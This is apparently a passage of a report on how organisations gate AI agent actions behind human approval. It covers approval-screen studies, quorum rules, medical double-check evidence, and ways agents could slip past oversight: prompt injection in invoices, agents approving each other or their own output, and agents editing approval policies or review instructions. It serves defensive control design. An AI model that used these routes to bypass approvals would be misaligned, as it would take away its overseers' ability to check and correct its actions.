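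The last screen showed the reviewer that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor, without labelling this a violation. Reviewers made the fewest unsafe approvals with this screen, but its advantage over the log could be chance. After adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower than with the log, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. There is better evidence that reviewers need the user's instructions and the earlier steps, which conventional prompts leave out. Volunteers found both fuller screens much more demanding than the short description.

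Even with the short description, Hossain's volunteers did better than Anthropic's testers, who approved 86% of dangerous commands. This is plausibly because the volunteers were only reviewing, and half of what they saw was bad. Anthropic's testers were busy coding and saw one bad command among many good ones, which is closer to how people use agents.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether people do better if they settle some questions in advance. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond the assigned task, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass. One group approved every action individually. Another first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending, sending, deleting and reading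 private data. (A third group had help from a model.)

Standing rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but participants who used them blocked about 40% of excessive actions, compared with 59.6% for those who judged every action. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they postponed most decisions. When asked, they approved two thirds of the excessive actions, compared with 40% in the group that judged every action. Of the 148 excessive actions that ran under standing rules, a person had approved 133 and an "allow" rule had let through the other 15.

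Fewer prompts therefore did not make people more careful. Having written the rules may have made participants more trusting, although the study can't confirm this. Part of the gap in approval rates comes from selection, because people who had chosen "never" for a category did not see its prompts. Late in recruitment, Yan also added participants only to the standing-rules group, so assignment was not fully random. Some of the overreach was also mild, such as a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which most people in every group approved.

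### Asking too often and asking too rarely

If a gate asks about everything, people stop reading or switch it off. If it asks about too little, a dangerous action runs without anyone seeing it. Anthropic's figures give a rough way to compare the two. The chance that a person stops a dangerous action is

chance that the gate asks × chance that the person refuses.

If a gate sends every action for approval, a reviewer who has already answered 50 prompts stops about 5% of the dangerous ones. If it sends so few that the reviewer stays as alert as early in a session, the reviewer stops 17% of the dangerous actions sent. The selective gate therefore does better overall if it sends more than 5/17, or about 29%, of all dangerous actions for approval. A rule that holds every payment and deletion could plausibly do that. But even if the gate selected every dangerous action, the reviewer would stop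 only 17% of them, so asking less often is not enough by itself.

The questions also have to be better, and people have more time for each one when they are asked less often. Hossain's fullest screen took about 17 seconds longer per request than the short description. That adds less than three minutes a day for 10 requests but 56 minutes for 200, and few people would keep reading through that many.

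Making more actions harmless lets an agent ask for approval less often without giving up protection. A sandbox confines an agent's commands to certain files and network destinations, so commands that stay within those limits don't need a person's approval. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (October 2025) introduced sandboxing to Claude Code. In its internal use, Anthropic found that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84%.

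The actions a sandbox has to permit still carry risk. Anthropic warns that an agent with network access can leak any data it can read, and one that can write to a project folder can damage the code in it. Claude Code's built-in sandbox confines shell commands, but not its file tools or the outside tools a user has connected. The sandbox therefore doesn't settle the question about the $5,000 transfer.

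Another way is to ask about several actions at once. Some systems group related calls into a single decision, and the coding agent Devin asks for approval of a plan and later of the finished code. But an approved plan leaves the details open, and the UT Austin lecture warns that approving a goal does not approve every way of reaching it. For routine work, the shop could show Mara's manager one list of the day's fifty refunds, with each order, amount and card, and tie the approval to a hash of the whole list. The manager would answer once instead of fifty times, and the agent could not change any entry afterwards. A fraudulent line in a long list is easy to miss, so unusual refunds should still need separate approval.

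Schrock recommends reserving personal approval for actions that are rare and truly dangerous, and handling high-volume actions with spending limits and lists of permitted payees. He also suggests monitoring the approvers, since someone who regularly signs within a second or two is probably not reading. A refusal rate of zero may mean either that earlier checks remove every bad request or that the approver accepts anything. To tell the two apart, an organisation can run drills, with the approvers' prior consent, in which the screen shows one action and the request contains another, and count how many people notice.

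## Requiring approval from two people

When only one person has to approve an action, a harmful one can get through if that person is careless or dishonest, or if someone steals their login. Under the two-person rule, an action runs only after two different people have approved it. An action's quorum is the set of approvals it needs, such as approvals from any two of three named people.

### Where the rule comes from

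In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder gave a bank's safe-deposit box and a nuclear weapon as examples of where two-key locks are used. *Multi-Party Quorum Authorization for High-Risk Agent Actions (EP-QUORUM)* (Schrock, 2026) adds large treasury payments and changes to production credentials. Schrock wants the same rule for agents so that neither a manipulated agent nor a single coerced approver can cause an irreversible action.

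NIST, the US standards institute, calls this rule "dual authorization" in SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls. Under the control, which myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization* reproduces, each organisation chooses which commands need two authorised people. NIST suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion harder. It also tells organisations to consider the risk of delay where public or environmental safety depends on an immediate response.

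A related control, reproduced in Tenable's *DUAL AUTHORIZATION*, covers moving or deleting audit records. It suits agents because an agent that could delete its own logs could hide its actions. Another NIST publication, quoted in The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-172 3.1.1e*, applies dual authorization to critical or sensitive operations that affect controlled unclassified information, a US government category of protected data.

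The EU's AI Act contains a narrower two-person rule for remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that matches visitors' faces to a list of people banned from a stadium. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the stadium may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

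Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), this requirement will apply from 2 December 2027. It will cover systems already in use by then only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

### How EP-QUORUM checks a set of approvals

EP-QUORUM extends Schrock's scheme for tying one person's approval to one exact action, and it is likewise an Internet-Draft without the IETF's endorsement.

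Suppose the shop's payment agent proposes to send $60,000 to a supplier's account, ACC-789. The shop's policy accepts approval from any two of three people: Jane in treasury, Omar in compliance and Lena, the finance director. Each approver reviews the transfer on a personal device and signs a record containing its hash. The payment service then runs these checks and refuses the transfer if any of them fails:

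1. Every signature must match the key registered for that approver, and the device must confirm that it verified the user. One invalid signature fails the whole set, even if two valid ones remain.
2. Every signature must cover the same action. If Jane signed for $60,000 and Omar for $6,000, there is no quorum.
3. Every approver must be on the policy's list, in the role that the list gives them. A genuine signature from the head of marketing does not count.
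4. The approvers must be different people, and none of them may be the initiator. A policy can switch off the rule that one person may not fill two places, but it is on by default.
5. The keys must differ too, and no policy can switch this off. The check catches somebody who has registered one phone under both Jane's name and Omar's.
6. The number of approvals must reach the threshold, which is two here.
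7. If the policy sets an order, the approvals must follow it. An ordered policy that needs two of three people accepts only the first two on the list, not any two.
8. Every approval must fall within a time window that starts with the first one. The default is 900 seconds, or 15 minutes.

The time window limits how long an attacker who has obtained Jane's approval can spend trying to get Omar's. However, the check compares the times written in the signed records, and an untrustworthy system could backdate those records. Schrock therefore requires the payment service to enforce expiry using a clock it trusts.

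It is also hard to prove who approved first. In earlier versions of the draft, each approver's record contained a hash of the previous approver's unsigned record. Software could prepare all the records in advance, so Omar could sign before Jane and the chain would still look correct. In the September 2026 version, an optional stricter mode makes Omar sign a hash of Jane's completed approval, which includes her signature and so doesn't exist until she has signed. This proves that Jane signed first, but not that Omar read her approval.

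The software that collects approvals must reject an unsuitable one as soon as it arrives. The payment service repeats every check before paying, in case that software is faulty or malicious. The service must also get the policy from a source it trusts independently. The format allows a threshold of one, so an attacker who could attach a policy to the request could require only one approval.

None of the checks tests for refusals. If Lena refuses the transfer but Jane and Omar approve it, it still has the two approvals it needs. Lena's refusal leaves a signed record, and Schrock lets the payment service decide how much weight to give it. A shop that wants any refusal to stop a payment has to add that rule itself.

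Three programs, written in different languages, apply these checks and give the same results on a shared set of test cases. Schrock describes this as a consistency check by one team, not as independent evidence, and claims no formal proof for the new chain of signatures.

### What a quorum does not prevent

Every check succeeds if Jane and Omar agree to steal the $60,000, or if somebody threatens both of them into approving the theft. Schrock forbids anyone who implements the scheme from calling it collusion-proof. The shop still gets a signed record of who approved the theft, which may deter Jane and Omar and will help an investigator.

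One person may also control two identities. The distinct-keys check stops a single phone from signing twice, but a person with two phones registered under two names passes as two people. The only protection is for the shop to confirm at registration that each name on the list belongs to a different employee.

A similar confusion arises with schemes that split a secret key into shares held by different people, where, for example, any two of three shares can rebuild the key. Rebuilding the key proves only that somebody combined enough shares. One person may have collected them all and done so without anyone reviewing the transfer.

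Approvers are more likely to rubber-stamp a request than to conspire. Schrock warns that adding approvers can make review worse, because responsibility is spread across the group and nobody feels that their own approval decides the outcome. As with single approvals, he reserves quorums for rare, serious actions. His draft also recommends recording when each approver first saw the request and when they signed, so that the payment service can give less weight to an approval given almost immediately. These times come from the software that collects the approvals, so they are only as reliable as that software.

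The approvers may also see different things. A manipulated system could show Jane an invoice for machinery and Omar one for insurance, while both sign the same transfer. Schrock recommends that software flag such differences and that, when valuable actions are approved in a set order, each approver see the earlier decisions. However, Omar may look less carefully once he knows that Jane has said yes.

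### Snowflake's multi-party approval

Snowflake, which sells a cloud platform for storing and analysing data, already offers quorum approval for administrators. Snowflake's *Multi-party Approval* describes this mainly as a defence against ransomware: an attacker with one administrator's account could disable the encryption keys and make all the data unreadable.

When someone attempts a protected operation, the database blocks it and returns an error with a request number. The requester submits a justification, and the approvers receive an email with a link to the request. By default, two approvals are enough, and a single rejection ends the request. After approval, the requester has to send exactly the same command again within three days, because the database doesn't run it automatically. A command with altered details doesn't match the approved request.

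Service users, the accounts that programs log in with, cannot be approvers, so an agent with its own service account can never supply an approval, however good its record. Approvers must have multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) and vote through Snowflake's web interface. The restriction on service users depends on the account type, so an administrator can defeat it by giving an agent an ordinary user's login.

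By default, Snowflake counts a requester's own approval towards the two if the requester is also on the list of approvers, so only one other person has to agree. An administrator can turn this off. A rule can also require only one approval, although Snowflake recommends at least two for every rule.

Snowflake protects the quorum itself more carefully than EP-QUORUM, which leaves most of this work to whoever maintains the register of approvers. Every Snowflake policy must require approval for changes to the approval rules, so an attacker with one administrator's account cannot switch them off. Nobody can delete an approver's account while that person serves under an active policy, and resetting an approver's password also requires approval.

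The protected operations are changes to security and administration, such as turning off AI guardrails or changing how long Snowflake keeps old data recoverable. Deleting a table is not on the list, so an agent could do it without a second person's approval, but it could not also shorten the recovery period on its own. This is a sensible way to save the approvers' time, as long as somebody notices the deletion before that period ends.

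Snowflake also allows far more time than EP-QUORUM. A request stays open for three days by default, and the requester then has three more days to run the command, so six days can pass between the request and the action. This suits a planned change of encryption keys better than a payment, where the supplier's bank details could change in the meantime. If no approver is available in an emergency, customers can file a formal ticket asking Snowflake's support staff to intervene, so the protection also depends on the support staff's own identity checks.

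### How much a second approver helps

Suppose a single approver misses one harmful action in five and approves it. If a second approver is equally careful and the two make their mistakes independently, the probability that both miss a harmful action is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, or one in 25.

Real approvers are rarely independent. Jane and Omar read the same screen, and a convincing fake invoice may fool both. Their correlation, r, measures how closely their mistakes coincide, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if both always miss the same actions. To calculate it, give each approver a score of 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. Then r is the probability of a joint miss minus m², divided by m(1 − m), the variance of one approver's score. Rearranging gives

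probability that both miss = m² + r × m(1 − m).

With m = 0.2 and r = 0.5, the result is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12. The second approver still helps, but three times as many harmful actions get through as when the two approvers' errors are independent.

Two approvers can be worse than one if sharing the job makes each person less careful. Correlation alone can't cause this, because even at r = 1 the formula gives m. But if m rises to 0.4 while r stays at 0.5, both miss with probability 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.28, compared with 0.20 for a single careful approver. At this correlation, adding a second approver makes a miss more likely once each person's miss rate passes about 0.31. With no correlation, the limit is about 0.45.

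If the shop asks all three people and accepts any two approvals, a harmful transfer succeeds when at least two of them miss it. For independent approvers, the probability is 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104. This is more than twice the figure for two people who must both agree, because there are more ways to get two approvals from three people.

Approvers also refuse actions that they should allow. Suppose each wrongly refuses a legitimate transfer with probability 0.1, and that all of them decide independently:

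| Rule | Harmful transfer approved | Legitimate transfer refused |
|---|---|---|
| One approver | 20% | 10% |
| Two approvers, both must agree | 4% | 19% |
| Three asked, any two approvals suffice | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| The same, but the first refusal ends the request | 4% | 19% |

The last row matches Snowflake's rule. If a single rejection ends the request, it succeeds only when the first two people to answer both approve, so asking a third person makes it easier to get two answers without making approval less strict. If a single rejection doesn't end the request, three reviewers wrongly refuse very few transfers but catch fewer harmful ones.

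Suppose that 10 of 1,000 transfers are harmful. One approver would let 2 of them through and wrongly refuse 99 of the other 990. Two approvers who must agree would let through 0.4 on average and wrongly refuse 188. For each additional harmful transfer stopped, the shop refuses about 56 more legitimate ones and needs up to 625 extra reviews. That may be worthwhile for a $60,000 transfer, but it isn't for a $40 refund. If harmful transfers are rarer than 1 in 100, stopping each one takes even more wrongful refusals and extra reviews.

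### Evidence from hospitals

Hospitals have the longest research record on second checks. Many require two nurses to verify certain drugs before giving them to a patient. *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) reports that the practice began in the United States in the 1960s as an application of engineering redundancy, and that nobody first tested whether it reduced errors.

*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a review by Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2020), found insufficient evidence that having a second nurse check medication lowers the rate of errors or harm. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, explain that only three of the studies in that review were of good quality. One linked double-checking to significantly fewer errors, another found no association, and the third measured only whether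 nurses followed the double-checking rule.

PSQH's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* interprets the same research more favourably. It counts seven studies that tested whether double checks were associated with fewer errors, and all seven found that they were. Both interpretations can be right if some of the reductions were too small to rule out chance.

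Even when a second check reduces errors, the reduction can be small. One older comparison, cited in *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medications with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking. That is 29% fewer errors, but it took nearly 1,200 second checks to avoid one error. The researchers who made the comparison doubted that the difference mattered clinically.

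Planted errors give a clearer test because the researchers know what the nurses should find. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) randomly assigned pairs of nurses to double-check or single-check during a simulated emergency. The double-checking pairs found more errors but still missed many. In one comparison, 7 of 21 double-checking pairs identified errors, against 2 of 22 single-checking pairs.

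The value of a double-check depends largely on whether the second nurse really checks. Westbrook and her colleagues observed 298 nurses giving more than 5,100 doses in a children's hospital, whose policy required independent double-checks for nearly 70% of them. Nurses checked independently for only 1% of those doses. For 93%, they shared information as they checked, which can lead the second nurse to confirm what the first has just said. Where the policy required a double-check, error rates were almost the same whether or not nurses did one.

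Where the policy let nurses choose which doses to double-check, the double-checked doses had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 for the rest. Because the nurses chose, other differences between the doses may explain part of the gap, but people may also check better when they have a reason to.

Westbrook's group then tested independent checking in a randomised simulation with 82 nurses. Nurses working alone found 66.3% of the planted errors, and independent pairs found 77.7%. Westbrook emphasises, however, that each nurse was about 10% less likely to spot an error when paired. She attributes this to social loafing, the tendency to make less effort on a shared task.

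These results allow a rough check of the arithmetic above. A nurse working alone missed 33.7% of errors, so two independent nurses who stayed equally careful would both miss 11.4%. The pairs missed 22.3%, which in the formula gives a correlation of about 0.49, almost the same as in the example. Loafing probably explains some of the extra misses. If each nurse's detection rate fell by a tenth, to about 60%, two independent nurses would both miss about 16%, and a weaker correlation would explain the rest.

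The benefit of working in pairs depended on experience. Experienced nurses found 63.2% of errors alone and 82.5% in pairs. Nurses with less than five years' experience found 73.0% alone and 67.0% in pairs, a difference that could be due to chance. Zhao and colleagues suggest that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague's work, and PSQH mentions cases in which a more experienced nurse talked a less experienced one out of acting on a suspected error.

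The second check also takes time. Westbrook estimates six to nine minutes per check, or about 300 nursing hours a day in one children's hospital. In a 2024 study she cites, Leah Konwinski and colleagues examined a children's intensive care unit that stopped requiring double-checks for high-risk drugs. Over 40 months and 4,417 patients, neither errors nor deaths increased, although other improvements during that time could have hidden some harm.

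### Two people watching an automated aid

People who approve agent actions are usually judging a machine's proposal, which is more like flying with automated instruments than checking a colleague's syringe. Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, tested whether a second person helps in that situation. She describes the experiment in *Automation*, a report for NASA, and published it with colleagues as *Automation bias and errors* (2000).

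The experiment used 144 students, who formed 48 one-person crews and 48 two-person crews. They flew simulated flights with an automated monitor that announced events and recommended responses. The monitor failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. The gauges and map were always correct, and the students knew that the monitor could be wrong.

On average, crews missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and obeyed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. A second person made no significant difference to either number. The events were not hard to see, since students in a separate experiment missed an average of 0.18 of six such events without the monitor, compared with 2.44 with it.

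Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction didn't help, and telling crews that they must verify the monitor's instructions made no clear difference. Teaching them about the errors people make with automated aids reduced the number of wrong instructions they obeyed to 2.59, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. On this evidence, training one approver to distrust a confident recommendation may do more good than adding a second approver without that training.

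### How far this applies to approving agents' actions

None of these experiments tested people who approve an AI agent's actions. In Skitka's crews, the pilot pressed all the buttons, while the co-pilot helped to monitor and also worked through multiplication problems. A co-pilot who noticed nothing had no effect on what the pilot did. Under a two-person rule, the action waits until the second approver responds, so an absent approver stops it. But an approver who answers requests between other tasks is in much the same position as the co-pilot, and can still click "approve" without looking.

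Software can also make approvers decide independently, which rarely happens on hospital wards. It can hide Jane's decision from Omar until he has answered and give him no chance to ask her what she thought. The hospital evidence favours hiding earlier decisions at least until everyone has voted, although Schrock advises showing them to each approver. The software can still compare what the approvers saw and warn them if the details differ.

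Even if approvers can't see each other's votes, they can make the same mistakes because they see the same screen. If an agent has placed a fake invoice in the request, both will judge the same fake. They would make fewer shared mistakes if they checked different evidence. For example, Jane could compare the invoice with the purchase order while Omar phones the supplier on a number from the original contract.

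Measurements by Hossain and colleagues suggest that a team should improve what the first approver sees before it recruits a second. At the rates they measured, two independent reviewers who saw only a short description would both approve 30% of unsafe requests and take about 33 seconds in total. One reviewer whose screen showed the consequences would approve 24% in the same time. The comparison is only approximate.

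Adding a second approver helps little if both approvers are inattentive. If two people independently missed dangerous commands as often as Anthropic's paid testers did, about 86% of the time, they would still let through about 74% of those commands (0.86²).

The hospital and cockpit studies measure honest mistakes, though, and the two-person rule also guards against theft and fraud. Suppose an attacker has stolen Jane's device and can sign as her. If Jane is the only approver, every fraudulent transfer succeeds. If Omar must also approve, a transfer succeeds only when he misses the fraud, which happens with probability 0.2, or 0.4 if sharing the job has made him careless. Even a mediocre second approver therefore blocks most of the fraudulent transfers, which no amount of training for Jane could do.

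### Which actions justify the delay

Two approvals make most sense for rare actions where a mistake would cost far more than a delay and where one dishonest or impersonated employee could otherwise do the damage alone. At the shop, these would include:

- payments above a high limit, or large first payments to a new account;
- permanent deletion of live data or its backups;
- deletion of audit logs;
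- changes to an agent's permissions, the approval rules or the list of approvers.

Changes to the approval rules should also require approval from two people, even though a person can reverse them in seconds. An attacker who can remove the two-person rule needs only one more step to do anything it was supposed to prevent.

Routine refunds and corrections shouldn't need two approvers, because they are too frequent for two people to review properly and a cap on the amount already limits the damage. Where the main risk is an honest mistake, the shop would do better to show one trained approver the consequences clearly. Zhao and colleagues similarly advise hospitals to reserve double-checks for higher-risk situations.

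Emergency actions that reduce an agent's power should need only one person's approval. If a payment agent starts sending money to strangers, whoever notices first should be able to stop it or revoke its credentials without looking for a colleague. Restoring its access can wait for two approvals, because the agent does no further harm while it is switched off.

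## Preventing an agent from approving its own actions

A second approval protects the shop only if it comes from someone other than the initiator, which includes both the agent that proposed the action and any person who asked for it. Suppose the shop's payment agent opens an invoice with a hidden instruction to send $60,000 to a stranger, and proposes the transfer. If the gate sends the transfer back to the same agent for approval, the hidden instruction will still be in the agent's context and will probably lead it to approve. Self-approval can also miss honest errors, because an agent that misread a $6,000 invoice as $60,000 is likely to misread it again when it checks.

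When an agent approves its own action, the correlation r in the formula for two approvers is close to 1, so the second decision stops almost nothing that the first let through. When a person initiates the action, fraud is also a risk, which is why Clark and Wilson had one clerk order goods and another authorise the payment.

The simplest way to enforce the rule is to compare the initiator's account name with the approver's and refuse the approval if they match. Every system needs this check, but two different names can still trace back to the same person, agent or source of error. This happens in five common situations, and each needs its own defence.

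### The agent works under its operator's login

Suppose Jane, who approves payments, runs the agent in a browser where she is logged in to the payment system. The agent's actions there reach the system under Jane's name, so the system can't distinguish them from hers. If the agent clicks "approve", the audit log will show that Jane approved the payment.

The agent therefore needs its own account, with no approval rights. Snowflake, for example, bars service users from acting as approvers. A delegated credential can identify the agent separately while following OWASP's advice to run tools in the requesting user's context. It names the agent and limits it to what the user may do, so the payment service can apply Mara's refund limit and still detect that she did not act in person. Schrock's approval records have an optional field that names the agent and the delegation it acts under. The approver's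 signature covers this field, but Schrock treats its contents as a claim that the underlying identity system must still verify.

Even with a separate account, the agent may still be able to reach Jane's session, so approval should also require something the agent cannot operate. Schrock recommends a key that stays inside the approver's device and signs only after a fingerprint or PIN. In some older systems, the company that runs the approval service holds the key and signs for the approver after a login. Schrock requires those approvals to be labeled, and advises the payment service to treat them as the company's statement that the approver agreed, not as the approver's own signature.

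### The person who requested the work approves it

Now suppose the agent has its own account, and Jane asks it to pay a supplier and then approves the transfer on her phone. The request and the approval carry different names, but both come from Jane. If she typed the wrong amount, she will probably overlook it again, and if she is stealing from the shop, nobody else sees the payment.

A requester's approval offers some protection against a manipulated agent, because the injected text reached the agent and not the requester. It offers none against the requester's own mistakes or dishonesty. The shop could reasonably accept Mara's own confirmation for a $40 refund but require somebody else's approval for a $60,000 transfer.

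Netresearch's *ADR-172* (2026), a design record for an extension that connects language models to TYPO3, makes blocking self-approval a setting. In a demonstration test, the software correctly paused an agent before it changed a web page, but the person who had started the agent could also approve the change. Netresearch added a switch that refuses approval from whoever started the run and keeps the run on hold so that a colleague can decide. Administrators are not exempt for runs they started themselves, because the right to act on every run does not make them a second reviewer. The person who started a run may still reject the held action, since a rejection never triggers an action.

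The switch is off by default, and an operator turns it on separately for each configuration. Netresearch chose this because one installation may contain an agent that edits pages and another that only reads them, and only the first needs a second person's approval. If an operator turns the switch on without appointing a second approver, runs will get stuck. Colleagues who share a login count as one person, so they cannot approve each other's runs.

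To stop people from approving their own requests through an agent, software has to record the requester when the task starts, pass that record to every sub-agent, and compare the approver with both the agent and the requester. Schrock's ban is narrower because it compares approvers only with the initiator, defined as the entity that proposes the action, typically an agent or automated process. A person who instructed the agent would therefore pass this check when approving the agent's action.

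The shop can close this gap by leaving Jane off the list of people who may approve that transfer. Schrock's August 2026 version lets the shop do this because the list must come from the shop's current policy or its authorisation server. The payment service must reject any approvers chosen by the software presenting the request, even if every signature is valid, which also stops an agent from choosing its own approver.

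When a service account starts a scheduled run in Netresearch's extension, the software records no human initiator, so the switch that blocks self-approval excludes nobody. The employee who set up the schedule could then approve whatever the agent does. An organization that wants to prevent this should record an owner for each scheduled task and treat that person as the requester.

### Two agents approve each other

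Suppose the shop has a payment agent and a compliance agent that approve each other's requests, so neither approves its own actions. If both read the same supplier mailbox, one malicious email can lead the payment agent to propose a transfer and the compliance agent to accept it. The request can also carry the attacker's text from one agent to the other. In either case, the transfer has a separate requester and approver, but no person has seen it.

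The approver may also be a sub-agent that the initiator created. The initiator usually writes the sub-agent's instructions, so the sub-agent's approval is close to self-approval even though the two agents have different names.

To detect this, software needs a record of where each agent came from. In *L3M*, Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026) describe such a record in a system they built at Amazon for running agents. A ledger lists every agent, its parent and its grant, which is the set of permissions it holds. A person issues the first grant. When a parent creates a child, the child's grant cannot exceed the parent's, so an agent gains no new permissions by creating a helper. Agents with the same parent cannot message each other unless a grant allows it.

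A shop could use a ledger of this kind to refuse approval from any agent that the initiator created or that shares a parent with the initiator. This would not help if the initiator and an unrelated approver both read the same poisoned email. For serious actions, the simplest safe rule is to require at least one approval from a person who did not request the work.

### One model fills both roles

Two agents can have separate accounts, instructions and owners but still run on the same language model. If that model doesn't recognise a sudden change of bank details as a common sign of fraud, neither agent will. Agents are often sold under product names that don't identify the model, so an operator may not notice that both use the same one.

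The defence against self-approval is to have a person or a different model approve the agent's actions, so that the decision does not depend on the agent's own model. In L3M, a second model reviews risky calls. By default it is a smaller model than the agent's, but if the operator has not configured one, the agent's own model does the review. An operator who wants an independent reviewer should therefore check that a separate model is configured.

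The reviewing model in L3M also has no tools, and the software ignores any tool calls in its reply. Injected text that reaches the reviewer can still cause a wrong verdict, but it cannot make the reviewer run a tool.

One false document can still fool two different models, so the reviewer also needs evidence from a source other than the agent. For example, software could fetch the supplier's registered bank account number from the accounting system, and the reviewer could check that it matches the one in the proposed transfer.

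### The agent can edit the rules or the approval

In the last situation, the agent bypasses approval by changing the approval system, without approving its own action in the ordinary sense. Suppose the shop's maintenance agent may edit configuration files, and one of those files lists the actions that need approval. If a mistaken or manipulated edit removes payments from the list, the gate will let them through without approval. An agent could also bypass the gate by changing the list of approvers or by writing to the channel from which the gate reads their answers.

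The agent should therefore have no write access to the policy, the list of approvers or the approval channel. L3M stores each agent's grant on a separate branch that only the agent's parent or a person can change, and the agent's file tools reject any path that leads there. An agent can issue grants to its children but never to itself. The one exception to this protection is an agent with the "wild" permission, which can use an unrestricted shell, so only the review of each command protects the files that contain its grant.

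Eisenach and colleagues apply the same idea to build instructions, which tell a computer how to turn source code into a working program. An agent may edit these instructions, but the system runs them only after a person has approved their exact contents. The approval is tied to a hash of those contents, so any later edit cancels it.

Schrock's Approver Directory links each approver's name to a key. Whoever controls it could register their own key under Jane's name and produce a signature that passes every check. Schrock requires the organisation to sign the directory with its own key. If the approval company manages the directory, one of the organisation's administrators or a quorum of existing approvers must also sign each new entry. The shop should not let an agent that proposes payments manage the directory.

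Ordinary documents can act as policy too. If the refund agent can edit the refund guidelines in the shop's knowledge base, it could raise the limit it later follows. *ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) describes a document management system that addresses this. Agents receive only published versions, and the author of a version cannot publish it, even if that author has the right to review other people's work. ContextNest enforces this rule in the API that changes a document's status, so a faulty or altered user interface cannot bypass it.

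The rule applies only in ContextNest's governed mode. By default, the system approves each new document as soon as somebody creates it, which suits a person who works alone. A line in a configuration file sets the mode, and another file in the same store lists the reviewers. Sulpovar and colleagues designed the system to reveal tampering and leave access control to other software, so an operator still has to keep agents from writing to those two files.

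### Who may approve code that Copilot wrote

GitHub combines several of these situations. A developer on GitHub proposes a change as a pull request, which others can review before somebody merges it into the main version. A project can require a certain number of approvals before a merge. Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant, includes a cloud agent that writes pull requests when a developer asks.

Copilot is listed as the author of the pull requests it creates, so a check that only compared account names would let the developer who requested one supply the approval. GitHub prevents this by tracing the request back to the developer. During a public preview, developers could not approve pull requests they had initiated by assigning an issue to Copilot, according to GitHub's *Reviewing a pull request created by Copilot*. By May 2026, GitHub let the requester approve but did not count that approval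 towards the required number. The September version of GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* has the same rule, which has an effect only if the project requires approvals.

Anyone with write access to the project can comment on Copilot's pull request to ask it for changes. A reviewer who does this may then be judging code written to their own instructions. If the changes are substantial, a careful team would have another person approve the result.

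Copilot also has a separate code reviewer. In July 2026, GitHub still described its reviews as comments that never counted towards the required approvals. Since 1 September, administrators have been able to let its approvals count, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*. The setting is off by default, and a company can leave it off everywhere or let each organisation or project decide. A project's administrators can also limit which files Copilot may approve. If somebody adds new code after Copilot approves, the approval lapses, as a person's would.

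GitHub's published rules do not make clear whether Copilot's approval can count for code that Copilot wrote. *Review output from Copilot* requires "another reviewer" to approve, but does not specify that the reviewer must be a person. The September announcement lists several limits on Copilot's approvals, but does not exclude Copilot's own pull requests. In a different announcement, GitHub extended full automatic reviews to pull requests from the cloud agent, which previously got only a limited review. Copilot therefore reviews its own agent's code, but the announcement does not mention approvals.

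If Copilot's approval counts, a project that requires one approval could merge code that one developer requested and Copilot both wrote and approved. No second person would have read the code, even though the ban on approval by the requester would have worked as GitHub describes it. Comparing the author's account with the reviewer's would not prevent this, because Copilot reviews from a separate account, copilot-pull-request-reviewer[bot].

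An administrator can find out by testing in an empty project with one required approval. Until then, a team should assume that the approval may count. It has several ways to make sure that a second person looks:

- leave Copilot's approvals off in projects where the cloud agent writes code;
- require two approvals, so that one has to come from a person who did not request the change, provided that no other bot's approval counts;
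- let Copilot approve only low-risk files, such as documentation.

GitHub also changed where Copilot's reviewer gets a project's written instructions, such as a list of security checks. In July, the reviewer took these from the project's existing version. By September, according to GitHub, it took them from the version under review, so that developers can test new instructions before merging them. A pull request can therefore contain the instructions for its own review. This was fairly harmless while the reviewer could only comment, but it becomes a weakness once the reviewer's approval counts.

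Administrators who turn approvals on should exclude the instruction files from what Copilot may approve. These include the .github folder and files named AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md, GEMINI.md and REVIEW.md. Administrators may also want to test what happens when a pull request changes both permitted and excluded files.

GitHub has a second approval step for running Copilot's code before anyone merges it. Many projects use GitHub Actions, a service that automatically runs tests and other programs when code changes. These programs may have access to passwords and other secrets, so by default they wait until a person has looked at Copilot's change and clicked a button. Since March, administrators have been able to remove this step to get test results faster, according to GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026). A project that removes the step and also accepts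 Copilot's approvals may never require a second person to look at the code.

Cursor, another coding tool, also has an agent that approves pull requests. In the forum post *Approval Agent won't approve Cloud Agent-created PRs*, a user reports that it declined a pull request from Cursor's own cloud agent and said the reason was a missing comment from Cursor's automatic bug checker. The user couldn't tell whether this was a bug or intended. Such a refusal can't replace a rule about who wrote the pull request, because the refusals could stop as soon as Cursor fixes the missing comment.

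### Five versions of the rule compared

| Design | Who is excluded | From what | When the rule applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | The person who asked Copilot for the change | Supplying a required approval | Whenever a project requires approvals |
| Schrock | The entity that proposed the action | Approving that action | Always |
| Netresearch | The user who started the agent | Approving a held action | Only if switched on |
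| Sulpovar and colleagues | The author of a document version | Publishing it for agents to read | Only in governed mode |
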